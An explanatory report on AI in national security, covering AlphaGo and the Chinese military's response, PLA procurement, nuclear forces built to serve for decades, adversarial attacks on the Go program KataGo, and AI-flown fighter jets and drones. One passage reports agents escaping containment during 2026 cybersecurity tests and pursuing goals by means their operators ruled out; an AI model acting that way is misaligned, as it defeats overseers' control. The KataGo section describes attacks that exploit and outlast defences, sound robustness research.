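# Artificial intelligence as a competitor in national security: how machines that outperform experts change strategic planning

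## What it means for a machine to outperform experts, and why defence planners care

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that take intelligence when people do them. For most of its history, AI was worse than skilled humans at nearly everything except calculation and a few board games. That changed in the 2010s, and AI systems now beat experts at tasks such as playing Go, simulated air combat, finding flaws in software and proving theorems. Several of these tasks matter in war or in preparing for it. Defence ministries buy submarines and missiles that serve for half a century, so they have to guess what AI systems will do further ahead than anyone can forecast. They also have to understand what developers are claiming today, which is difficult.

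### How a machine learns a task

Programmers wrote the rules of early AI by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was one such system, as Horowitz (2018) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Machine learning replaces the handwritten rules with numbers that a computer adjusts until the program does well on data. A spam filter, for example, uses past mail to work out how heavily each word should count when it identifies junk. Most current systems use deep learning, in which the numbers are arranged in a neural network, a stack of layers that each transform the output of the layer below.

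In training by examples, the trainer supplies inputs together with the right answers. The network guesses, and the computer measures how far the guess is from the right answer, then adjusts every number in the network slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network recognises pictures it has never seen. A team at the University of Toronto trained an eight-layer network this way in 2012, using labelled photographs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, calls the result a landmark, because only six years earlier researchers had struggled to train networks with more than two hidden layers.

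Training by reward requires a score but no correct answers to learn from. About a year after the Toronto result, another team used it to train networks on Atari video games. The networks received the raw screen image and tried moves, and training made them more likely to choose moves that led to higher scores. They had no human games to copy, and they outscored expert players on some titles. In a variant called self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, gained part of its strength through self-play.

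A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. After further training with examples and rewards, it can answer questions, translate and write code. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. An agent is a language model with access to tools. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug opens the files, changes a line and runs the tests. If they fail, it uses the error message to try again.

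Pruet and colleagues conclude from this history that deep learning will solve any challenge on which success can be measured, if it has enough computing power and data. The claim deserves caution because OpenAI sells these models and because any failure can be attributed to too little computing power or data. The more useful part of the claim is the condition that success be measurable. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable punishment, has no score comparable to winning or losing at Go. Its success is the absence of an attack, and great-power wars are too rare to supply many examples. Pruet and colleagues concede that progress has so far been greatest on problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics. A computer can also check proposed solutions to many of those problems quickly, so a system can make a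 million attempts and keep the one that works, but no such check exists for a campaign plan.

### What the claim covers

A machine outperforms experts when it gets better results than skilled humans on a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. A claim of this kind should also include the cost. Without these details, it has no definite meaning.

In 2025, leading AI systems exceeded PhD-level experts on science benchmarks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international scientific assessment. The task is answering test questions, and the usual measure is the share of correct answers. Somebody has already chosen each question and knows the answer, so a system could do very well on these tests and still be a poor judge of which experiment a laboratory should run next.

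A comparison between a machine and human experts should describe the experts as fully as the machine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, and any important differences between the test the humans took and the one the model took. If all the experts came from a single research group, the result may reflect that group's abilities more than the profession's.

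A model's performance depends more than it used to on how much computing power it uses to answer. Since late 2024, developers have let models work through a problem at length before answering. This uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model rather than to train it. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks models can't do with little inference compute become feasible with enough of it. The same model may therefore fall short of experts with little compute and beat them with a lot, so an intelligence service that uses little compute to test a rival's published model will probably underrate it.

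A machine can outperform experts on average and still make much larger errors in rare cases. Suppose a human navigator misjudges a ship's position by 10 kilometres every time, while a machine is off by 2 kilometres in 99 cases out of 100 and by 500 kilometres in the other. The machine's average error is (99 × 2 + 500) / 100, or about 7 kilometres, which is better than the navigator's, even though one ship in a hundred runs aground. These figures are invented, but the same pattern could go unnoticed whenever a test reports only a mean. The problem is worse in war, because an enemy looks for the rare cases in which the machine fails and tries to bring them about.

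An average can also understate how dangerous a system is. An attacker trying to get into a rival's network needs to succeed only once, and a thousand failed attempts may use up nothing but computing time, so a system with a very poor average could still be extremely dangerous. Planners have to ask which statistic matters for the intended use, and the answers for missile warning and hacking are nearly opposite.

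### Narrow systems and frontier models

AlphaGo is a narrow system, one built or trained for a single kind of task. It cannot play chess or route a convoy. A planner can assess it fairly easily by asking whether the task has military value and how well the test conditions match those in the field. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is harder to assess. The same model can draft a memo, write software and argue about strategy, and nobody has tested it on everything a general might ask of it.

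AI's abilities are also uneven. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reported that general-purpose models excel at complex work yet fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Specific failures like these go out of date quickly, so planners should not rely on a rival's model having them. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for extraordinary capability in narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. They also observe that improvements in mathematics, coding and writing tend to arrive together. Both observations can be true, because a new model can improve in every area and still be much better in some than in others. A country that leads in one area will therefore probably lead in several. But a model's skill at writing code is weak evidence that it can judge an opponent's intentions, because that task has far less training data and no quick way to check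 the answer.

### Forces that serve for half a century

Mara Karlin, a former US defence official, divides the making of strategy into diagnosis, decision and assessment in Brookings' *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy* (2018). Officials form a view of the strategic landscape and where it is heading, decide when and how to use national power, and later check whether their judgments were right. Defence planners put the strategy into practice by estimating what rivals will be able to do, choosing forces to deter or defeat them, and asking the legislature for money. A ministry's program of record is what it has formally planned and funded.

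The Columbia-class submarine shows how long the estimates have to hold. The US Navy bought the first boat in fiscal year 2021 and intends to buy the last in 2035. It wants twelve in total, to replace fourteen older Ohio-class boats. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) describes their single mission as staying hidden at sea with nuclear missiles aboard. This gives the United States a second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate after a first nuclear attack.

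*USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the lead Columbia-class boat has recovered from a slump in shipyard work that threatened to push delivery past 2030. It gives the class a service life of 42 years without refuelling, so the lead boat would retire around 2070. If the twelfth boat also takes seven years from purchase to delivery, it will serve from 2042 to 2084. *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy is already spending that sum on five Columbia-class boats and nine attack submarines.

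All of this depends on the submarines being hard to find. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called submarines on patrol "at present, virtually undetectable" and promised to hedge against better methods of hunting them. That was a sensible position in 2018, but nobody has an estimate of how detectable they will be in 2084. Pruet and colleagues go further, using the class to argue that AI could speed up science more than the planning system can absorb. That claim depends on how much weapons-relevant research AI can do.

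The LGM-35A Sentinel, a land-based nuclear missile, has had more trouble. The Air Force chose it after a 2014 study and wanted it to serve through 2075, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In January 2024 the estimated cost of each missile rose from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars, enough that the law required the Pentagon to certify the program as essential. The Pentagon did so, put the cost of a modified program at $141 billion, and withdrew an earlier development approval. In *Delivering deterrence*, the U.S. Air Force now promises a first capability in the early 2030s, nearly two decades after the decision. Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, reports that the program has assembled an inert missile upright and expects flight tests to begin in 2027, although Congress's auditors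 had expected the first one in March 2028.

The old Minuteman III missile remains on alert. Army Recognition's *Modernized Minuteman III nuclear missiles to remain backbone of US strike force* gives its entry into service as 1970 and its expected design life as ten years. It may now stay in service until 2050. The planned service life of the Ohio-class submarines has already been extended from 30 years to 42, and the Navy may extend up to five of them again. Because replacements arrive late, weapons tend to outlast the assumptions behind them by more than originally planned.

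Some parts of a weapon can be upgraded during its service life. The Air Force has replaced many of the Minuteman's components several times, and the Columbia submarines should receive a new missile around 2040. But an upgrade cannot easily change a submarine's hull or the decision to rely on hiding. Planners also spread the risk across missiles, submarines and bombers, which fail in different ways. Some analysts want to give up the land-based missiles because they consider the submarines invulnerable, but this argument depends on the forecast that submarines will remain hard to detect. If that forecast proved wrong before the force could change, the result would be a strategic surprise, meaning a rival's development that upsets the assumptions of a defence plan too fast for the plan to adapt.

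### Who or what is competing

Analysts framed the problem in recognisable terms in 2017 and 2018, before language models attracted much military interest, and their work is best read as history. Allen and Chan wrote a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, which a Washington think tank lists as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). They compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and proposed that policy should preserve the American lead, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce catastrophic risk. Horowitz likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, and left open who would gain. If military AI grew out of commercial products, it would spread quickly and the pioneer's lead would be short; if it needed secret research or very expensive computing, the rich powers would pull ahead. Horowitz put most weight on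 adoption, which means changing an organisation so that it can use a technology well. Britain's navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies made the carrier a floating airfield. Karlin objected that the debate concentrated on the battlefield and neglected the people who decide whether to fight. Some of this work is now dated. Horowitz expected narrow systems to matter most for two decades, but the later *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* already covers language models and frontier AI. The point about adoption has lasted better. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, made a similar one when he told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

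"Competitor" can mean different things. The most familiar meaning is a rival state that uses AI as a tool. Planners then need to judge what AI adds to the rival's forces, and how soon. This meaning covers the Chinese military's response to AlphaGo, autonomous drones, and the use of AI to find software flaws and research weapons. It also covers the proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI projects, which makes sense only if a government fears what another will do with such a project.

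AI can also compete with a country's own experts and staffs, even when no enemy is involved. This happens when a program beats a pilot in a simulator, or when a planning officer's courses of action (the candidate plans put before a commander) look worse than a machine's. Horowitz's theory of adoption, which uses fighter pilots as an example, predicts trouble whenever an innovation threatens the status of an organisation's elite. Karlin saw a subtler difficulty in that officials may rely on AI to help them decide whether to use AI. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, extend the concern to the decision to go to war. The evidence comes from air-combat trials, experiments with AI as a military planner, and targeting in the 2026 Iran war, where AI was used against an enemy and also substituted for some of its own side's analysts.

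The remaining possibility is an actor that no one controls. An agent could become one without any ambitions of its own if it pursued its assigned goal by means its operators ruled out, on computers they do not supervise. In 2018 Horowitz mentioned Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence but set them aside. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, as Ben Hayum of CNAS recounts in *Sovereign Agents*. Escaping from a test is far less serious than waging a campaign against a state. Still, engineers who discover an intruder in a power grid may be unable to tell a stray agent from one that a hostile government sent, and a government could retaliate against the wrong party. Rival states both have reason to fear a stray agent, unlike a better missile that only one of them holds. AI that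 finds and exploits software flaws is the kind most directly relevant to this danger, which the proposal to threaten rival AI projects is partly meant to address.

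## AlphaGo and the Chinese military's response

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program developed by the London laboratory Google DeepMind, won four games of a five-game Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. Go is a Chinese board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Officers of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), held seminars on the result and drew conclusions about how machines might one day command in battle. How much the match changed Chinese plans is less certain than people usually claim.

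### How AlphaGo chose a move

A computer could in principle play Go perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts the number of sequences at roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game in moves. In chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, so there are around 10^123 sequences. In Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, so there are around 10^360. No computer can search that many sequences in either game. Chess programs instead look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach, but many researchers thought this approach was hopeless for Go because its positions are so hard to score.

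AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the number of positions it had to search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human expert's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play older versions of itself and trained it to favour moves that led to wins. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Training it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, largely solved this problem.

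AlphaGo chooses a move by simulating many continuations of the game. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that a human expert would consider and shifts to other moves if those turn out badly. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. The networks alone played about as well as the best earlier programs, but with search AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

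The version that played Lee had a similar design. During the match it made a move so strange that Lee got up and left the room. According to *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023), AlphaGo estimated the odds of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. Like P in the formula above, that number predicts human behaviour and does not measure how good the move is. A move with such a low P gets almost no bonus, so it must have done well enough in the simulations to outweigh what the program had learned about expert habits.

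Lee won the fourth game. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) recounts that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, until Lee played a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. One commentator thought Lee had begun to read the program better.

### Learning without human games

Nineteen months later, DeepMind showed that the human games had been unnecessary. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a successor that began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its single network outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. After each batch of games, training brings the estimates closer to the actual results and the move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training on those choices improves the network, which then makes the next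 search stronger.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. It then played the version that had beaten Lee, under the time limits used in Seoul, and won 100–0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. The team also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

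AlphaGo Zero should interest a strategist more than the first AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. The first AlphaGo's skill could be attributed to learning from human experts, but AlphaGo Zero became far stronger without studying human games.

### How Chinese officers read the match

The PLA has little recent combat experience and usually learns from other countries' wars. The analyst Elsa Kania (2017) argues in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language military writing, that it learned about AI from AlphaGo's match. *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, carried a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. The summary was dated 2 April 2016, eighteen days after the last game. According to an account from *The Economist* relayed in American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019), participants in an academy workshop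 concluded that an AI could devise better "tactics and stratagems" than a human in a game comparable to a war-game. A Chinese commentary that Kania quotes likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander.

Influential PLA strategists took the match as evidence that AI could do the kind of analysis commanders do, perhaps better. The PLA's Joint Staff Department called for the use of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. PLA writers also studied Deep Green, a 2000s project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to generate courses of action for a commander and predict the outcome of each.

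These ideas belong to the doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare. In Chinese military writing, modernisation runs from mechanised forces to "informatized" ones, which depend on networks and data, and then to intelligentized ones, in which AI matters as much as information technology does now. Some authors expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders would then supervise machines without approving each action. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the top military commission's science and technology arm, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In October 2017 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that the military should speed up its intelligentization.

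Kania did not treat this as a settled plan. In 2017 the PLA had no formal AI strategy that Kania could find and no agreed theory of how AI would change war, and some PLA writers warned that AI was not all-powerful. The PLA's command habits could also either encourage or hinder its use of AI. Senior officers often bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves, and a system meant to give them a clear view of the whole battlefield would suit that habit. But officers who are unwilling to delegate to subordinates may also be unwilling to delegate to a program. The PLA also serves the Communist Party, which has its own reasons to distrust unpredictable software. In 2017 the technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they called the Party corrupt and incompetent.

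### Was it a "Sputnik moment"?

In July 2017, sixteen months after the match, China's government released its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's premier centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. It also set out military uses for AI, including support for command decisions, war-gaming and simulation, and equipment. Because of this timing, commentators have called the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science in the late 1950s.

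An essay from the Hoover Institution holds that AlphaGo's demonstration of the apparent superiority of Western AI caused concern that helped "to some extent" to prompt strong state support. The seminars show that senior officers were paying attention. Chinese censors also banned live streams of AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, but the ban is weak evidence of embarrassment at the highest level because, as Kania (2017) points out in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, Google itself was a sensitive subject in China, where its services were blocked.

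Chinese interest in military and civilian AI predated AlphaGo's March 2016 match in Seoul, which complicates the account of the match as China's Sputnik moment. In December 2015, Liu Zhong of the National University of Defence Technology was already talking about building an "external brain" for command and control. Pang Hongliang announced an "intelligentization" revolution in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, on 28 January 2016, about six weeks before the first game. On the civilian side, an industrial plan of May 2015 covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing, and the head of the search company Baidu was lobbying that year for a national "China Brain" project. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, two months after the match, which left little time to draft it from scratch.

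The United States also gave China reasons to act. The Pentagon had made AI and robotics central to its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its technological lead, and the Obama administration published a national AI research plan in October 2016. Kania finds that PLA researchers followed the Third Offset closely and feared a new "generational gap" between the two militaries.

The match therefore probably accelerated a shift that had already begun. Nobody has identified a Chinese budget line or program that exists because of AlphaGo, and doing so would require internal documents. But the match did supply an argument that a general with no technical training could follow. American planners could not have detected this argument from satellite photographs or weapons tests.

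### What the Chinese military buys and fields

Procurement records are better evidence than essays about future war because they show what the PLA is paying for. In September 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting civilian firms and universities to work for the armed forces. The report examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutes still held eleven of the top fifteen places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than any other group.

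That comes to about three contracts per firm, so there are many new suppliers, but each is minor. The researchers also relied on firms' own reports of their ownership, and they leave open whether the fusion policy caused the change. Still, it is harder for the United States to block many small suppliers with sanctions than a few state conglomerates, and it had not sanctioned most of these firms.

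The PLA asks for a broader range of systems than AlphaGo might have suggested. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests for bids from the same two years, concentrating on those for command, intelligence and targeting. Some were for systems that would predict political events from news and social media. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and many concerned ways of finding American ships and submarines. Those are directly relevant to the Columbia-class submarines, whose value depends on staying hidden until the 2080s.

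The study also supports part of Kania's 2017 reading. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA values decision-support systems partly because it sees them as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. Command also remains a frequent topic in the PLA's newspaper. In a count published by NDU Press (2025), the press of the US National Defense University, 132 of 370 *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 mentioned intelligentization. Of these, 40 covered military decision-making and 27 covered unmanned weapons.

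A request for bids is evidence of what a military wants. Most of these requests had modest budgets, deadlines were often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon, which fits experiments and prototypes. The requests don't include classified purchases. Outsiders can't easily check the work because the requests have disappeared from the internet and the researchers withheld citations due to the sensitivity of the material.

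There is much less evidence of what Chinese units actually use. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a military parade in September 2025 that featured ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The parade showed that the hardware exists, but not how well the software works. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, and PLA researchers consider AI-enabled battlefield command a distant prospect. The PLA would most likely use these systems close to China's coast. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, places the PLA's current focus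 on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula.

The technology has also changed since 2016. AlphaGo was a narrow system, whereas the PLA now also works with general-purpose language models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The report cites Chinese procurement records for servers able to run the models DeepSeek and Qwen as part of a command system, and describes other uses ranging from hacking exercises to writing medical records. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

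### How far Go resembles war

The comparison between Go and war fails in several ways. Go's rules never change, both players see every stone, and a simple count determines the winner. Most importantly, a computer can easily play the game millions of times. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because it had a perfect simulator of Go. No military has a perfect simulator of war, and a program that trained for 4.9 million games in a flawed one would become expert at exploiting its flaws.

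American analysts at workshops that the think tank RAND held in 2017 judged decisions in Go "far simpler to address than in nuclear war", as quoted in American Go E-Journal. They still thought it reasonable to expect AI to play parts of military war-games at a superhuman level by 2040, and worried that commanders would trust such a system too much.

Hidden information has proved a weaker barrier to AI than it first seemed. Libratus, a poker program, beat leading professionals although it could not see their cards. AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, a computer game in which each side scouts for the enemy while building an army, and a player has around 10^26 possible actions at any moment. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games of Dota 2, a team battle game that also hides information from players. Scharre observes that these programs had the same units and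 information as their opponents and won through better command and control. An AI agent also beat an experienced pilot in simulated dogfights, relying on shots that training rules forbid humans to take.

Changes to the rules caused far more trouble. Whenever Dota 2's makers added a character or altered the map, OpenAI's engineers had to modify the model by hand because it adapted badly to even modest changes. Once, the audience chose a poor set of characters for the AI team, which kept using its familiar tactics and played badly. Libratus's opponents also found situations it handled poorly, and its developers fixed those weaknesses overnight. The fixes worked because the rules of poker were the same the next morning, whereas in war the enemy could have introduced a new weapon by then.

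AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a narrow victory over a larger but less certain one. Governments, however, care a great deal about how much they win or lose. A campaign plan with a 90% chance of success may be unacceptable if the other 10% includes a nuclear exchange, so somebody has to decide how bad each outcome would be before a machine can optimise anything.

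### The KataGo experiments

Even in Go, where every condition favours the machine, a superhuman program had a weakness that an opponent could exploit. KataGo is a free Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's and plays far better than any human. In experiments published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

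The attacker beat KataGo even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. It lures KataGo into building a group of stones in a large ring and then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Letting KataGo search more deeply reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The trick also worked to some extent on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

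The obvious remedy is to train the program on the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested two defences of this kind and a third that used a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three. They won 91% against a version of KataGo whose developers had added examples of the trap to its training, 81% against a program that had trained over repeated rounds against an attacker that was also training against it, and 78% against the program with the different network. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

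These results show why ranking systems by a single number can mislead. Go players use Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to win about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, and the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. But KataGo beats every amateur who plays ordinary Go, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can put those three in order. A ministry that ranked its own AI and a rival's on one scale could be misled in the same way, because average strength reflects only the opponents a system has met so far.

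KataGo's defenders had fixed rules, unlimited practice and a known attack to study, and they still failed. This doesn't show that every military AI has a flaw this bad, but anyone who thinks a targeting or command system will do better in the field should have to prove it. Planners should ask how long skilled attackers have tried to defeat a system and how much access they had to it, and weigh the answers at least as heavily as the system's average score.

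Open access to models also creates a risk for China. Anyone can download versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, so a foreign intelligence service can practise attacks on models closely related to those the PLA is installing, even if the PLA has modified its own copies. Keeping a model secret makes this harder, but the ring attack's success against unfamiliar Go programs suggests that secrecy alone is not enough. A second system trained in the same way might share the first one's flaw, so it would be a poor backup.

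## AI fighter pilots, autonomous drones and the value of numbers

Researchers have taken dogfighting further from the simulator into the physical world than any other military skill. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight, and in September 2023 software from the same research effort flew a real jet against a crewed one. By the end of 2026 the US Air Force had ordered two pilotless combat aircraft into production. At each step the software lost some advantage it had in the simulator.

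### The AlphaDogfight trial

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to build trust in autonomous systems, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted them. Eight teams wrote programs to fight at close range in simulated F-16s. *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020) describes a first round in which these programs fought five written by the laboratory. The teams later competed against each other. The winning program, from a small Maryland contractor called Heron Systems, then beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0.

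The program had already recorded 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs. The pilot, Banger, had watched the earlier rounds and flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger's evasive flying delayed defeat, but that Banger never fired a shot.

Five bouts against one pilot are a small sample, although a given side would win 5–0 only one time in 32 if the opponents were equally matched. The test conditions are a bigger reason for caution. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA* article on the trial, both aircraft were open-source computer models, and the program had perfect information about its own aircraft and its opponent's.

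Perfect information is a large advantage in a gunfight. If a target crosses at 200 metres per second and a shell takes half a second to reach it, the shooter has to aim 100 metres ahead. A 5% error in the estimated speed moves the aim by 5 metres, about half the wingspan of an F-16, so the burst probably misses. A human estimates the speed by eye while turning hard, whereas Heron's program could read it from the simulator.

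### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA's teams loaded their software into a real aircraft in early December 2022, less than three years into the program, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft, the X-62A, is a modified F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit with a switch to turn the software off. It made 21 flights for the project by September 2023, when it flew against a crewed F-16, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to 1,200-mile-an-hour encounters less than half a mile from the other jet. The safety pilots never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

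Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the officers in charge said the software had performed well but declined to give its record against the F-16, so the public does not know who won. The officers said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely in air combat. They seem to have done that, which is an achievement, but it is a much weaker result than AlphaDogfight's 5–0.

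Even the safety record provides limited evidence. If the software required human intervention on one flight in ten, a run of 21 flights without any would still happen about one time in nine. The software also changed over the 21 flights, so they were not repeated trials of one system. Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over that period, or nearly 5,000 per flight.

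That pace of change may be the project's most useful result. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's safety-trip system with letting engineers revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. The teams sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air.

In more recent flights, AI agents have had less help than a simulator gives them. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, describes tests in which AI agents made 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft. This is closer to combat than receiving the enemy's exact position from a computer. But an intercept only requires closing on another aircraft, which is easier than outfighting it, and we cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many intercepts the agents attempted. The Air Force is also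 expanding the test fleet. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that more F-16s able to carry AI agents have started flying with pilots aboard.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in late 2026

The main American product of this work is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), a pilotless jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. Its goal is to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

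These goals have changed quickly. In March officials were still reviewing an earlier plan for about 100 aircraft by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. By September the target was at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). The fiscal year 2027 budget request, which would start procurement, includes $996.5 million for the program and another $150 million for advance procurement.

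Both designs have now fired a real air-to-air missile, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that each shot was at a digital target. The tests therefore show that the drones can carry and launch the weapon, but they provide little evidence about whether the drones could find and hit an aircraft that was trying to escape. Both types are due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, but the Air Force has promised only limited details about it.

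A CCA also depends on people more than the phrase "AI fighter pilot" suggests. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury from the cockpit by giving it high-level directives. The software works out how to carry out the orders the human gives. After the 2020 trial, DARPA's Timothy Grayson imagined a similar arrangement, in which pilots would concentrate on managing the battle while AI handled the aircraft.

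The Air Force is buying the software for this job separately from the aircraft. Six companies are competing, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, a year after ordering the airframes. Buying the aircraft first is a reasonable way to deal with weapons that stay in service after the assumptions behind their design stop holding. All the companies must write for an architecture that the government owns, so the Air Force can replace poor software without replacing the jet.

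Other countries are at a similar stage. Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, both comparable drones, have fired air-to-air missiles (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Turkey's shot brought down an aerial target, which neither American test attempted. Britain has unveiled a program called Storm Fighter and a fighter drone called Brontanax. China's progress is harder to judge, because its 2025 parade and its military's requests for bids reveal little about how well such aircraft fly.

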